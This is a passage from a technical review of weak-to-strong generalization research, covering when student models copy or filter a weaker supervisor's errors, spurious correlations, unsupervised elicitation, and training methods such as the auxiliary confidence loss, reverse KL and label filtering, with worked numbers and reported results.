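A student may disagree with its supervisor because it has filtered out an error or because it has missed something true. Suppose a supervisor scores essays as 3 × quality + 1 × length, and its student, which has no access to length, learns 3 × quality. Their misfit is 1. If length has nothing to do with merit, the student has removed the supervisor's error and its scores are now perfect. But the supervisor's scores were already perfect if longer essays really are better by that amount, and the student's are then worse. The supervisor's scores, the student's scores and the misfit are the same in both cases.

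Li and Cai prove that, in general, no amount of unlabeled data can show whether a student is better than its supervisor. They construct two scenarios that look the same without the correct answers, one where the student is better and one where it is worse. Any method for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

In Li and Cai's simulations, between 100 and 750 correct labels were enough to decide a whole set of such comparisons correctly 90% of the time, depending on how many comparisons there were and how much they overlapped. This is useful if people can check a small sample of answers, but weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where they may not be able to check any.

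### What the linear model leaves out

Li and Cai's results assume that the same linear learner is trained on each supervisor's labels. Roughly, if the labels are a blend of two supervisors' labels, the trained student is the same blend of the two students. The assumption holds for a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model. It also holds for training that stops early, if the student starts from zero and the labels do not affect when training stops. The SciQ probes nearly meet it, but Burns and colleagues trained them with logistic regression instead of squared error.

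The assumption doesn't hold for the way developers usually train language models. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the features shift with the labels. Developers also tend to adjust settings such as the learning rate for each new set of labels, which breaks the linearity. Li and Cai list losses other than squared error as an open problem for their method, and all their experiments are synthetic.

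The basic link between misfit and gain still holds under some of these changes. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The paper also drops the requirement, which neural networks generally do not meet, that the student's possible functions form a convex set. It instead studies blends of several strong models, for which the result holds up to an error term that shrinks as the blend includes more models.

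Even for linear students, error splits cleanly into inherited and filtered parts only if the student just finds its best fit. Many training methods also shrink the student's answers toward zero. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the true value is 1 and the student always learns half the value of its label. It learns 0.5 from correct labels and 1, the right answer, from a supervisor that wrongly labels the value as 2. Wrong labels can therefore give better results than correct ones when the supervisor's bias happens to cancel the student's. The floor on the student's error then no longer holds, and PGR can exceed 1.

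A bigger omission is the student's prior knowledge. The linear student has none, so it can learn only what the supervisor's labels provide. *What Makes a Strong Model?* finds that the supervisor's blind spots limit such a student and that, to match the supervisor, the student discards information it could have learned.

Nonlinear students can sometimes get past those blind spots. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the weak model recognizes only easy signals, but some of the examples it labels correctly also contain a harder signal, which the strong model learns. Similarly, if a supervisor recognizes cats only by their ears, some of the photos it labels correctly will also show whiskers. The student can learn about whiskers from these photos and then recognize a cat whose ears are hidden. This setup still leaves out pretraining, which gives a real student a good idea of the task before it sees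 any weak labels.

### Predictable by which student, and from how much data

Errors that a person can easily describe may still be impossible for a student model to copy. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer on the longest 30% of questions, and length has nothing to do with which answer is right. A linear student with one feature for the right answer and one for length cannot copy these errors, because a weighted sum of the two features cannot reverse the answer only when the question is long. Its best fit ignores length and puts a smaller weight on the right answer than it would with correct labels, so it gets every question right, as it would if the errors were random.

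A fine-tuned neural network can learn to reverse its answers on long questions, and in the OpenAI experiment students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than the weak model's natural errors. The same labels can therefore harm one student but not another. Burns and colleagues also argue that a supervisor's errors must be judged relative to the particular student.

An error can be systematic even if no realistic student could predict it. For example, a supervisor could decide when to be wrong by putting each question through a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles text into what looks like a random number. It would make the same mistake every time it saw the same question, so its error would be systematic by the metrologists' definition. But a student could not predict its answer to a new question, and would treat its mistakes like random flips.

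More labels average out the supervisor's random errors, but they also give the student more chances to learn the systematic ones.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* works out this trade-off for linear students that have exactly the same capacity as their teachers. The teacher's mistakes come from noise in its own training data, but once it has finished training they are fixed, so to the student they are systematic. If there are at least as many weak labels as coefficients, the student can work out the teacher's coefficients exactly and gains nothing. With fewer labels, many different students would fit equally well, and the training method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. This loses some of the teacher's signal and some of its error. The student beats the teacher when it loses more of the error, which happens only for an intermediate number of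 labels. (In some cases there are two separate ranges that work.)

The paper finds that when the student has more features than the teacher, how much error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. If labels are scarcer, adding too many eventually eliminates the gain, but if features are scarcer, adding labels is safe and even useful. The paper also cites Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found in trained language models that adding teacher-labeled examples eventually drove the student's advantage toward zero, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

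Whether an error is predictable therefore depends on the student and its training data. An error is predictable if the student can learn to anticipate it from the labels it is given and what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a supervisor gets one kind of question wrong, and that kind comes up once in 5,000 questions. A student trained on 10,000 weak labels will see the mistake about twice and will probably not learn it. A student trained on 10 million will see it about 2,000 times and could learn it, so the smaller experiment would not reveal the problem.

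## Shortcuts that supervisor and student share

Burns and colleagues built most of their error patterns by hand. Outside the laboratory, a supervisor often picks up a predictable error from its own training data. The usual example is a model trained to tell cows from camels. Most cow photos show pasture and most camel photos show desert, so the model can do well by using the ground instead of the animal, but it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

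The link between background and answer is a spurious correlation, because it holds in the data but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Photos that break the link, such as cows on sand, form the minority group. A model that uses the shortcut can score well on average while failing on most of the minority group, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

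A student can learn the supervisor's shortcut in two ways. If the student's unlabeled photos include cows on sand, the supervisor will label many of them "camel", and the student can fit those labels by relying on the background. If the photos include no such cows, the supervisor's labels may all be correct, but the rule "grass means cow" fits them as well as the correct rule does. In that case, the student can learn the shortcut without copying any errors.

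### Two shares of minority examples

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, studies how the student is affected by the minority group's share of the labeled data that trained the supervisor and by the group's share of the unlabeled data that the supervisor then labels for the student.

Like Li and Cai, Liu and colleagues model fine-tuning as linear regression on a pretrained model's fixed features. Core features (the animal) determine the right answer, and group features indicate only whether the background is typical. Both models can represent the correct rule, and a supervisor with unlimited correct labels would learn it exactly, regardless of its share of minority examples. The supervisor makes errors because its labeled examples are limited and noisy. The student does better because its features mix the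 animal with the background less, so it has less to estimate.

The result is simplest when the two models' group features have nothing in common and the student has a very large number of weak labels:

supervisor's error = K × [p + (t − a)² × M]

student's error = K × [1 + (b − a)² × M]

Here *a* is the minority share in the supervisor's labeled data, *b* the share in the student's unlabeled data, and *t* the share in the test data. M measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor, and *p* is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses. K grows with the noise in the supervisor's training labels and shrinks as the number of those labels increases.

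Suppose that *a* is 0.4, the test is balanced (*t* = 0.5), *p* is 2, M is 20 and K is 1. The supervisor's error is then 2.2, and the student's depends on its own data:

| Minority share in the student's data | Student's error | Gain over the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (same as the supervisor's) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the two shares. In the last row, the student is worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels can't fix this because the formula already assumes an unlimited number of them.

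The student doesn't have access to the group features that the supervisor uses, so it learns the supervisor's average response to the animal across the backgrounds in the student's photos. The supervisor is most accurate on the mix of backgrounds it was trained on, and the student learns this more accurate behavior if its photos have the same mix. With a different mix, the student learns how the supervisor behaves in cases where the supervisor had little training data, and more photos only make the student copy that behavior more exactly.

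The test share *t* doesn't appear in the student's formula, so this student does equally well, or equally badly, on typical and atypical photos even when its supervisor does not. When the two models share group features, the gain is generally smaller, and the best mix for the student may no longer be the best mix for the supervisor.

### Birds, faces, cats and dogs

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, one of which, BG-COCO, they made themselves.

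| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Minority share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |

In Waterbirds, for example, only 56 of the 4,795 original training photos show a waterbird on land. The researchers formed all ten pairs from five pretrained image models and had the less accurate model in each pair supervise the other. They trained only the final layer of each model, which keeps the experiment close to the linear theory.

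When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases (ten pairs on four datasets). When the supervisor had learned from the original skewed data, moving the student's data from the skewed mix to a balanced one reduced the gain in 32 of 40 cases. Worst-group accuracy followed the same pattern on the three datasets that have a clear worst group.

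This second result is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct for a biased supervisor by giving the student a more balanced sample. Some invented numbers help explain it. Suppose the supervisor is right on 98% of typical photos and 40% of atypical ones, where the background points to the wrong answer. If 5% of the student's photos are atypical, about 4.9% of its weak labels are wrong. If half are atypical, 31% are wrong, and nearly all of those are on atypical photos, so balancing the sample has mostly added examples of the supervisor's mistake.

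*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in a broader setting. When the data differ from what the supervisors were trained on, plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student performing worse than its supervisors.

### Retraining on the confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they pick out the unlabeled examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on those alone, still using the supervisor's labels. (OpenAI's confidence loss also relies on the student's own confidence.)

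They also replace the usual cross-entropy loss with generalized cross-entropy, which gives less weight to labels that the student finds very unlikely:

loss = (1 − *P*^q) / q

*P* is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. In the earlier example of a confident student, the wrong labels pulled about 25 times as hard as the correct ones. Setting *q* to 0.7, one of the values Liu and colleagues tried, makes the two pulls about equal.

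The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and data mix. All three failures involved a biased supervisor and balanced student data. The average improvements below are relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a 32% improvement would raise an accuracy of 50% to 66%.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
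| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | (no clear worst group) |

The worst-group figure for Waterbirds averages a 10% improvement when the supervisor's data were balanced and the student's skewed, and a 32% improvement when the supervisor's were skewed and the student's balanced. In the second case, the student's confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. Selecting them therefore undid the balancing, so the student retrained on data that resembled the supervisor's. When Liu and colleagues retrained on all the examples instead, worst-group accuracy in this case was 8.6 points lower. Going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 2.4 points.

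A student could improve on waterbirds in forests by training on fewer of them because their labels were often wrong and the student's features already held a good deal of information about birds. The remedy works if a student that sees correct labels for typical photos tends to learn to recognize the bird. It would probably fail if the student's own features made the background easier to use. Liu and colleagues tuned the method by grid search. When they needed a validation set, they took it from balanced test data with correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels would not have.

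Another approach is to correct the supervisor before training the student. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) used supervisors trained with extra penalties for unfairness or fragility, and compared students trained with and without the same penalties. Fairness and robustness carried over much better when both models were trained with the penalties. Privacy did not carry over at all.

### Does a stronger student see past the shortcut?

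Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that the student separates the animal from the background better than its supervisor does. They argue that a strong model may have learned during pretraining where cows and camels live, so it can represent "typical background" very simply, while a weaker model needs a more complicated representation. The assumption is plausible, but the evidence that larger models rely less on shortcuts is mixed.

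Older studies of image classifiers disagree about whether larger models do worse on minority groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that models large enough to fit their training data perfectly did. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best of the large ones had 42.4%. Pham, Chan and colleagues pointed out in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) that this trend came from training that gave minority examples extra weight. With ordinary training, they found that size never hurt the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language task, but size made no difference on photos of celebrities. Models trained from scratch didn't improve with size at all, so the benefit probably depends on what a large model learns in pretraining.

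Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, ran the largest comparison, of 194 public models that match images with text. They tested the models without training them on the tasks, and used a rank correlation to measure how closely performance followed size (1 means the order is identical and 0 means no relationship).

| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
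|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (overall accuracy) | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair color, with gender as the shortcut (worst group) | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Type of car, with two shortcuts at once (worst group) | 0.05 | 0.41 |

On the car task, where both the background and an object placed beside the car can mislead the model, model size predicted almost nothing about performance. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on the worst group of cars, but the car results varied a lot and went up nearly as often as down. The quality of the training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, though the two sets of models may have differed in other ways.

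Two older studies found that larger language models relied more on shortcuts. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to exploit accidental patterns in the examples in their prompts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found the same among LLaMA 2 chat models judging whether one sentence follows from another, except when the models reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest model did best on most of the datasets, so it had the understanding it needed but did not use it when it answered immediately.

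*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same data. All three had picked up accidental patterns from that data, such as leaving out a friendly opening line when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

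These studies trained or tested models with correct labels, or with no task training, but weak-to-strong training removes one of the ways a capable model can escape a shortcut. Which feature a model uses depends on how reliably the feature predicts the labels and how easily the model can extract it from the input. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how a model can stop relying on an easy but unreliable feature. Once the shortcut fits the majority examples, they have little further effect on training, and the few examples that contradict the shortcut start to dominate. In capable models this can overcome the preference for the easy feature, but only if those few examples are labeled correctly. A supervisor that uses the shortcut will label cows on sand "camel", so the examples that should correct the student reinforce the shortcut instead.

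### When another feature is more prominent than the truth

Like weak-to-strong training, some methods assume that a strong model can already do the task, but they use no labels for it. Unsupervised elicitation tries to find what a model represents as true, using only the model itself. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on simple questions that people can check, in the hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones.

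Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find the wrong feature. It searches a model's activations for a signal that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Whether the statement is true fits this description, but so does whether a professor agrees with it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), from Google DeepMind, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the requirement, and found in experiments that unsupervised methods like CCS seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

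Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Some were prompting methods, including one in which the model labels its own worked examples over several rounds. Others were linear probes, trained by CCS, set to the direction in which the activations vary most (PCA), or trained on easy comparisons of numbers. This part of the study used Llama 3.1 8B.

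The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K math problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues chose one solution of each pair at random and gave it an irrelevant feature:

- When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- With extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
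- With a change of tense, most stayed within 2 points.

They suspect that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most prominent of the three to the model.

Other tests used data that already had a competing feature, with prompts that clearly stated the intended task. LIAR is a set of political statements labeled for factual accuracy, and in this version a statement's political leaning was unrelated to whether it was true. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. For a set of online comments, the prompt asked which were sexually explicit, and the answers from every method except the one that builds its own examples matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

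Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that one of them might have found the truth even if the most prominent one hadn't. They weighted each probe by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy number comparisons. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided the political shortcut on LIAR, but they did not help with the comments. Mixing CCS with training on easy questions only sometimes did better than either alone.

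The other two challenges caused similar trouble. One was skewed data, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Canavan and colleagues asked the methods to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when 99% or 100% of the unlabeled examples were safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75 (on the ROC AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing), and only with the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. It scored 0.87 with that model and 0.67 with the smaller one, which suggests that a stronger model can sometimes keep the truth more separate from other features. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), their shorter account of the work, notes that scores were already low on balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

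The last challenge mixed math problems with political claims that have no right answer. The larger model did not help. The methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the math, and the method that builds its own examples ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and weak labels could well help by pointing the student toward the truth. How much they help should depend on whether the supervisor shares the student's shortcut. For example, two supervisors might both judge statements like those in LIAR with 75% accuracy. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other judges half of the statements correctly and marks the rest true if they lean left.

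| Share of weak labels that fit each rule | Supervisor with random errors | Supervisor with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true?" | 75% | 75% |
| "Does it lean left?" | 50% | 75% |

The first supervisor's labels clearly favor the truth, but the second's fit both rules equally well. A student choosing between the rules would follow whichever is more prominent to it, which on LIAR was usually political leaning. More labels from the second supervisor would not settle the choice.

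## The auxiliary confidence loss

Some methods let the student overrule its supervisor's labels, because more labels from a biased supervisor will not teach the student to ignore the bias. The best known is the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to plain fine-tuning. It rewards the student for keeping its own answer when a weak label contradicts that answer. The loss gave their best results on language tasks, and later papers often use it as a baseline.

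### How the loss works

On a yes/no question, plain fine-tuning compares the student's probability of "yes" with the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability of "yes". The training loss is lowest when the two match. The confidence loss changes the number that the student has to match:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer

The hardened answer is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this answer counts relative to the supervisor's.

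Suppose that α is 0.75, the threshold is 0.5, and the right answer to both of these questions is "yes":

| | Student is right | Supervisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability of "yes" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak label | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Target in plain fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Target with the confidence loss | 0.825 | 0.175 |

When the student is right, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer, whereas plain fine-tuning would have pulled it toward 0.3. When the supervisor is right, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training reinforces a mistake that plain fine-tuning would have corrected. The formula favors the student's answer in both cases because it does not depend on who is right.

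The rounding is important. If the mixture used the student's unrounded 0.8, the first target would be 0.675, and the student would still drift toward the weak label, only more slowly.

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label can no longer put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's answer (if the threshold is also 0.5). With a maximum of 0.75, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, weak labels can overturn the student's answers only indirectly, through what the student learns from other questions.

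Burns and colleagues did not fix the threshold at 0.5 but set it separately for each batch of 32 questions, so that exactly half of the hardened answers were "yes". Suppose a student leans toward "yes" on everything and gives four questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would harden all four to "yes", and the student would grow more confident in answering "yes" to everything. A threshold of 0.75 would harden two to "yes" and two to "no". This adjustment made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but it helped a lot in a few cases.

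The loss also weakens the pull toward the supervisor's errors late in training. In the earlier example of a confident student, the wrong labels together pulled about 25 times as hard as the correct ones. With α at 0.75, they pull about 6 times as hard. They stop pulling once the student's confidence in the right answers to the mislabeled questions drops to 75%, so the student still answers those questions correctly.

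### Results on OpenAI's language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the tasks, the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. Burns and colleagues had tuned the method only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the GPT-4 result is a fair test of the method.

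Students trained with the loss agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, a student agreed with its supervisor less often than it was right. On yes/no questions, this can happen only if the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. (In the earlier test of 100 questions, the two figures were equal when the student copied exactly half.)

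The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. For students much larger than their supervisors, stopping training at the best point, rather than the point chosen using the weak labels, raised PGR by 15 points with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

These large students knew a lot about the tasks before any fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also tried putting a few weakly labeled questions into the student's prompt, without any fine-tuning. For the largest students, this worked at least as well as plain fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting. So the loss probably helps partly by stopping training from damaging answers that the student already had right.

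### Where it helps little or does harm

The loss is useful if the student is right more often than the supervisor on the questions where they disagree. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student, on its own, is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 43% of yes/no questions, and the student is right on 79% of those. If the student's own accuracy is only 65%, it is right on 55% of the questions where they disagree. Keeping its own answer is then hardly better than deferring to the supervisor, and the student loses much of what it could have learned from the labels.

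This fits the results for smaller students, which did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also failed on some tasks where larger models do worse even after training on correct answers.

EleutherAI found no statistically significant benefit with its much smaller pair of models. A second test, less sensitive to extreme values, also fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079). The team pointed out that OpenAI's own curves show almost no effect at this scale. It estimated that the student had roughly 250 times as much training compute as the supervisor, assuming compute grows with the square of model size, while OpenAI's models spanned a ten-million-fold range.

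EleutherAI also tested a variant that replaced the hardened answer with a penalty on uncertainty, and another that trained the student only on questions it was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues had found that losses that only push the student's predictions away from 50% did less well than their main method, and did badly when one answer was much more common than the other.

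The main method has a similar problem with unbalanced data. If 1% of computer commands are malicious and the student has to find them, a batch of 32 will usually contain none, but the threshold will still harden 16 answers to "malicious". Nearly half of the student's hardened answers will then be wrong, and each makes up three quarters of a target. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the right share from the supervisor's labels instead. That works only if the supervisor gets the overall share about right, which it won't if it misses most of one class.

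The loss also does not suit every task. Hardening needs a short list of possible answers, which questions with written solutions do not have. In OpenAI's own experiments, the confidence loss was the best method only for the language tasks, while training in smaller steps worked best for chess. For reward modeling, the best method was to first train the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

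The confidence loss can also do harm when the supervisor has something to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes tests in which GPT-4o-mini was supposed to learn a style from a weak teacher without losing its own accuracy. OpenAI does not let outsiders change the model's loss, so the researchers imitated the confidence loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the strong model. The model became more accurate but learned less of the style. The same trade-off should arise with human supervisors, who may know less than the student about chemistry but more about what they want.

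### Reversing the comparison

A different approach is to change how the loss measures the difference between student and supervisor. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which depends on the direction of the comparison:

forward KL = sum over answers of supervisor's probability × log (supervisor's probability / student's probability)

reverse KL = sum over answers of student's probability × log (student's probability / supervisor's probability)

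Plain fine-tuning in effect minimizes the forward version, which heavily penalizes a student for ruling out any answer to which the supervisor gives some probability. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that this suits weak supervisors poorly, because the small probabilities they give to unlikely answers are mostly noise. With the reverse version, a student can concentrate on the supervisor's most confident answers and ignore the rest.

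That argument is clearest when there are many possible answers. With only two, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student matches the weak label exactly, but they differ in how hard they pull the student toward it. Suppose the student is 99% sure the answer is "yes" and the weak label is 0.3. By the same measure of pull as before, forward KL pulls with a strength of 0.69 and reverse KL with a strength of about 0.05. Reverse KL therefore works a bit like a mild confidence loss, because it barely moves a confident student, whether the student is right or wrong.

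Yao and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL without the term that rewards the student for staying uncertain. This loss is lowest when the student is completely confident in whichever answer the supervisor prefers. Supervisor labels close to 50% have little effect because they pull the student only weakly toward either answer.

They ran their main comparison on GPT-2 models of four sizes, which had to predict which of two replies people had preferred. There were 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset:

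- Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12.
- Reverse cross-entropy did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10.
- Students trained with a reverse loss at least matched their supervisors in 10.

Tests with the similarly small Pythia models showed the same trends. In this study, adding OpenAI's confidence term to ordinary cross-entropy improved results only modestly, and reverse cross-entropy with the term did consistently better.

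Yao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. Like the similar results described earlier, the proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and that only its last layer is trained. The researchers acknowledge that their models were small and that reverse KL could amplify a very noisy supervisor's errors or a biased one's prejudices. The risk of amplification is a serious limitation here, because reverse losses help the student ignore the supervisor's doubtful answers but not its confident mistakes, and supervisors often make systematic errors with confidence.

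### Deciding question by question

The confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the student to predict whether it knows the answer. (A different Lang and colleagues studied the "incredible" and "horrible" reviews.) If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, slightly adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

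The student learns to predict whether it knows the answer to a question by training on its own right and wrong answers to ARC, a set of science questions with known answers. Its predictions on new questions look sensible. It gave itself a 99.6% chance of knowing whether "cancer" is the disease that occurs when cells divide without control, but only 13.4% for whether nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolved in rain form "acid snow".

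Their study is also one of the more useful independent tests of the confidence loss. The student was always Qwen-14B. The figures are PGRs on three of OpenAI's 22 language tasks:

| Supervisor | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
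| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

On average, the confidence loss improved on plain fine-tuning by 6 points, reverse KL by 7 and selective training by 19. The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases and made no real difference in one. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the student with a GPT-2 supervisor was less accurate than GPT-2 (62.2% against 64.9%).

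Selective training, unlike the other methods, uses correct answers from ARC. To help estimate how much these answers contribute, Lang and colleagues included a control model that trained on them as an additional task but used all the weak labels unchanged. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the control gained about 15 points over plain fine-tuning, while the full method gained 24. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on good data, and the rest from choosing between labels.

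The student's self-assessment also has to work on the new task, which Lang and colleagues measured with ROC AUC. After training on ARC, the student predicted its own success well on SciQ (89%), fairly well on BoolQ (79%) and CosmosQA (80%), and poorly on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense (64%). On the GSM8K math problems it scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing. They say the results show some generalization across tasks and difficulties, but the math score is a bad sign for a method intended for problems that people cannot check.

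### Filtering generated answers

When the student has to write out a solution, developers can still filter the training data. The method Shi and colleagues used on math problems, described earlier, kept a question only if the supervisor repeatedly gave the same answer. An older method compared the supervisor's answer with the student's.

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, trained Llama 2 70B on solutions from much smaller models. In one experiment the supervisor was Gemma 2B, which solved 25.2% of the GSM8K test problems. After plain fine-tuning on its solutions, the student solved only 29.0%. On the harder MATH problems, the student solved 10.0% after plain fine-tuning, slightly less than its supervisor's 11.6%.

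The student then solved the training problems itself, with four of the supervisor's solutions in the prompt as examples. A problem was kept only if both models reached the same final answer. Two models rarely make the same mistake on a problem with many possible wrong answers, so agreement is fairly good evidence that an answer is right. The best student trained on the filtered solutions scored 60.1% on GSM8K.

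In a second stage, they used the problems on which the two models disagreed. If the improved student kept giving the same answer when asked repeatedly, they treated that answer as correct and trained the student to prefer it to the supervisor's. The student they had carried forward improved from 56.0% to 64.5%.

Much of these large gains over plain fine-tuning came from the filter avoiding damage to the student's existing ability. The student solved 56.5% of the problems with four examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, and plain fine-tuning had lowered that by more than 27 points. With better examples in the prompt, the student reached 64.1% without fine-tuning, and training on filtered solutions added less than one point.

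The supervisor did contribute something, since the student's score fell slightly when Yang and colleagues built the second stage's comparisons entirely from the student's own answers. They also tried the method on OlympicArena, a set of very hard competition problems, where the student with examples in its prompt scored lower than its supervisor (8.6% against 11.8%). The full method reached 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for plain fine-tuning, a difference of only ten problems out of 313.

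A newer method does not consult the student at all. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. The network learns from a benchmark with known answers, and they then use it to pick the most trustworthy weak labels on other benchmarks. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model supervised the 13-billion-parameter version on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

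| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on the labels the supervisor was most confident about | 75.1% |
| Student trained on the labels the network trusted most | 80.9% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 81.2% |

In one of the test's most striking cases, filtering the weak labels by the supervisor's own confidence barely helped, but filtering them by its activations recovered nearly all of the possible gain. With Qwen3 models, randomly chosen weak labels already recovered most of the possible gain. The trust network also does worse when the task format changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so it needs correct answers from a fairly similar task.

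The table also shows a weakness of PGR. The student trained on randomly chosen weak labels learned almost nothing from them, but its PGR is 0.83 because it was already 30 points better than its supervisor before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student, and on their scale the same result is 12%. Some of the highest PGRs for the confidence loss may also reflect the student's ability before training.

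### When the student's first answer is worse

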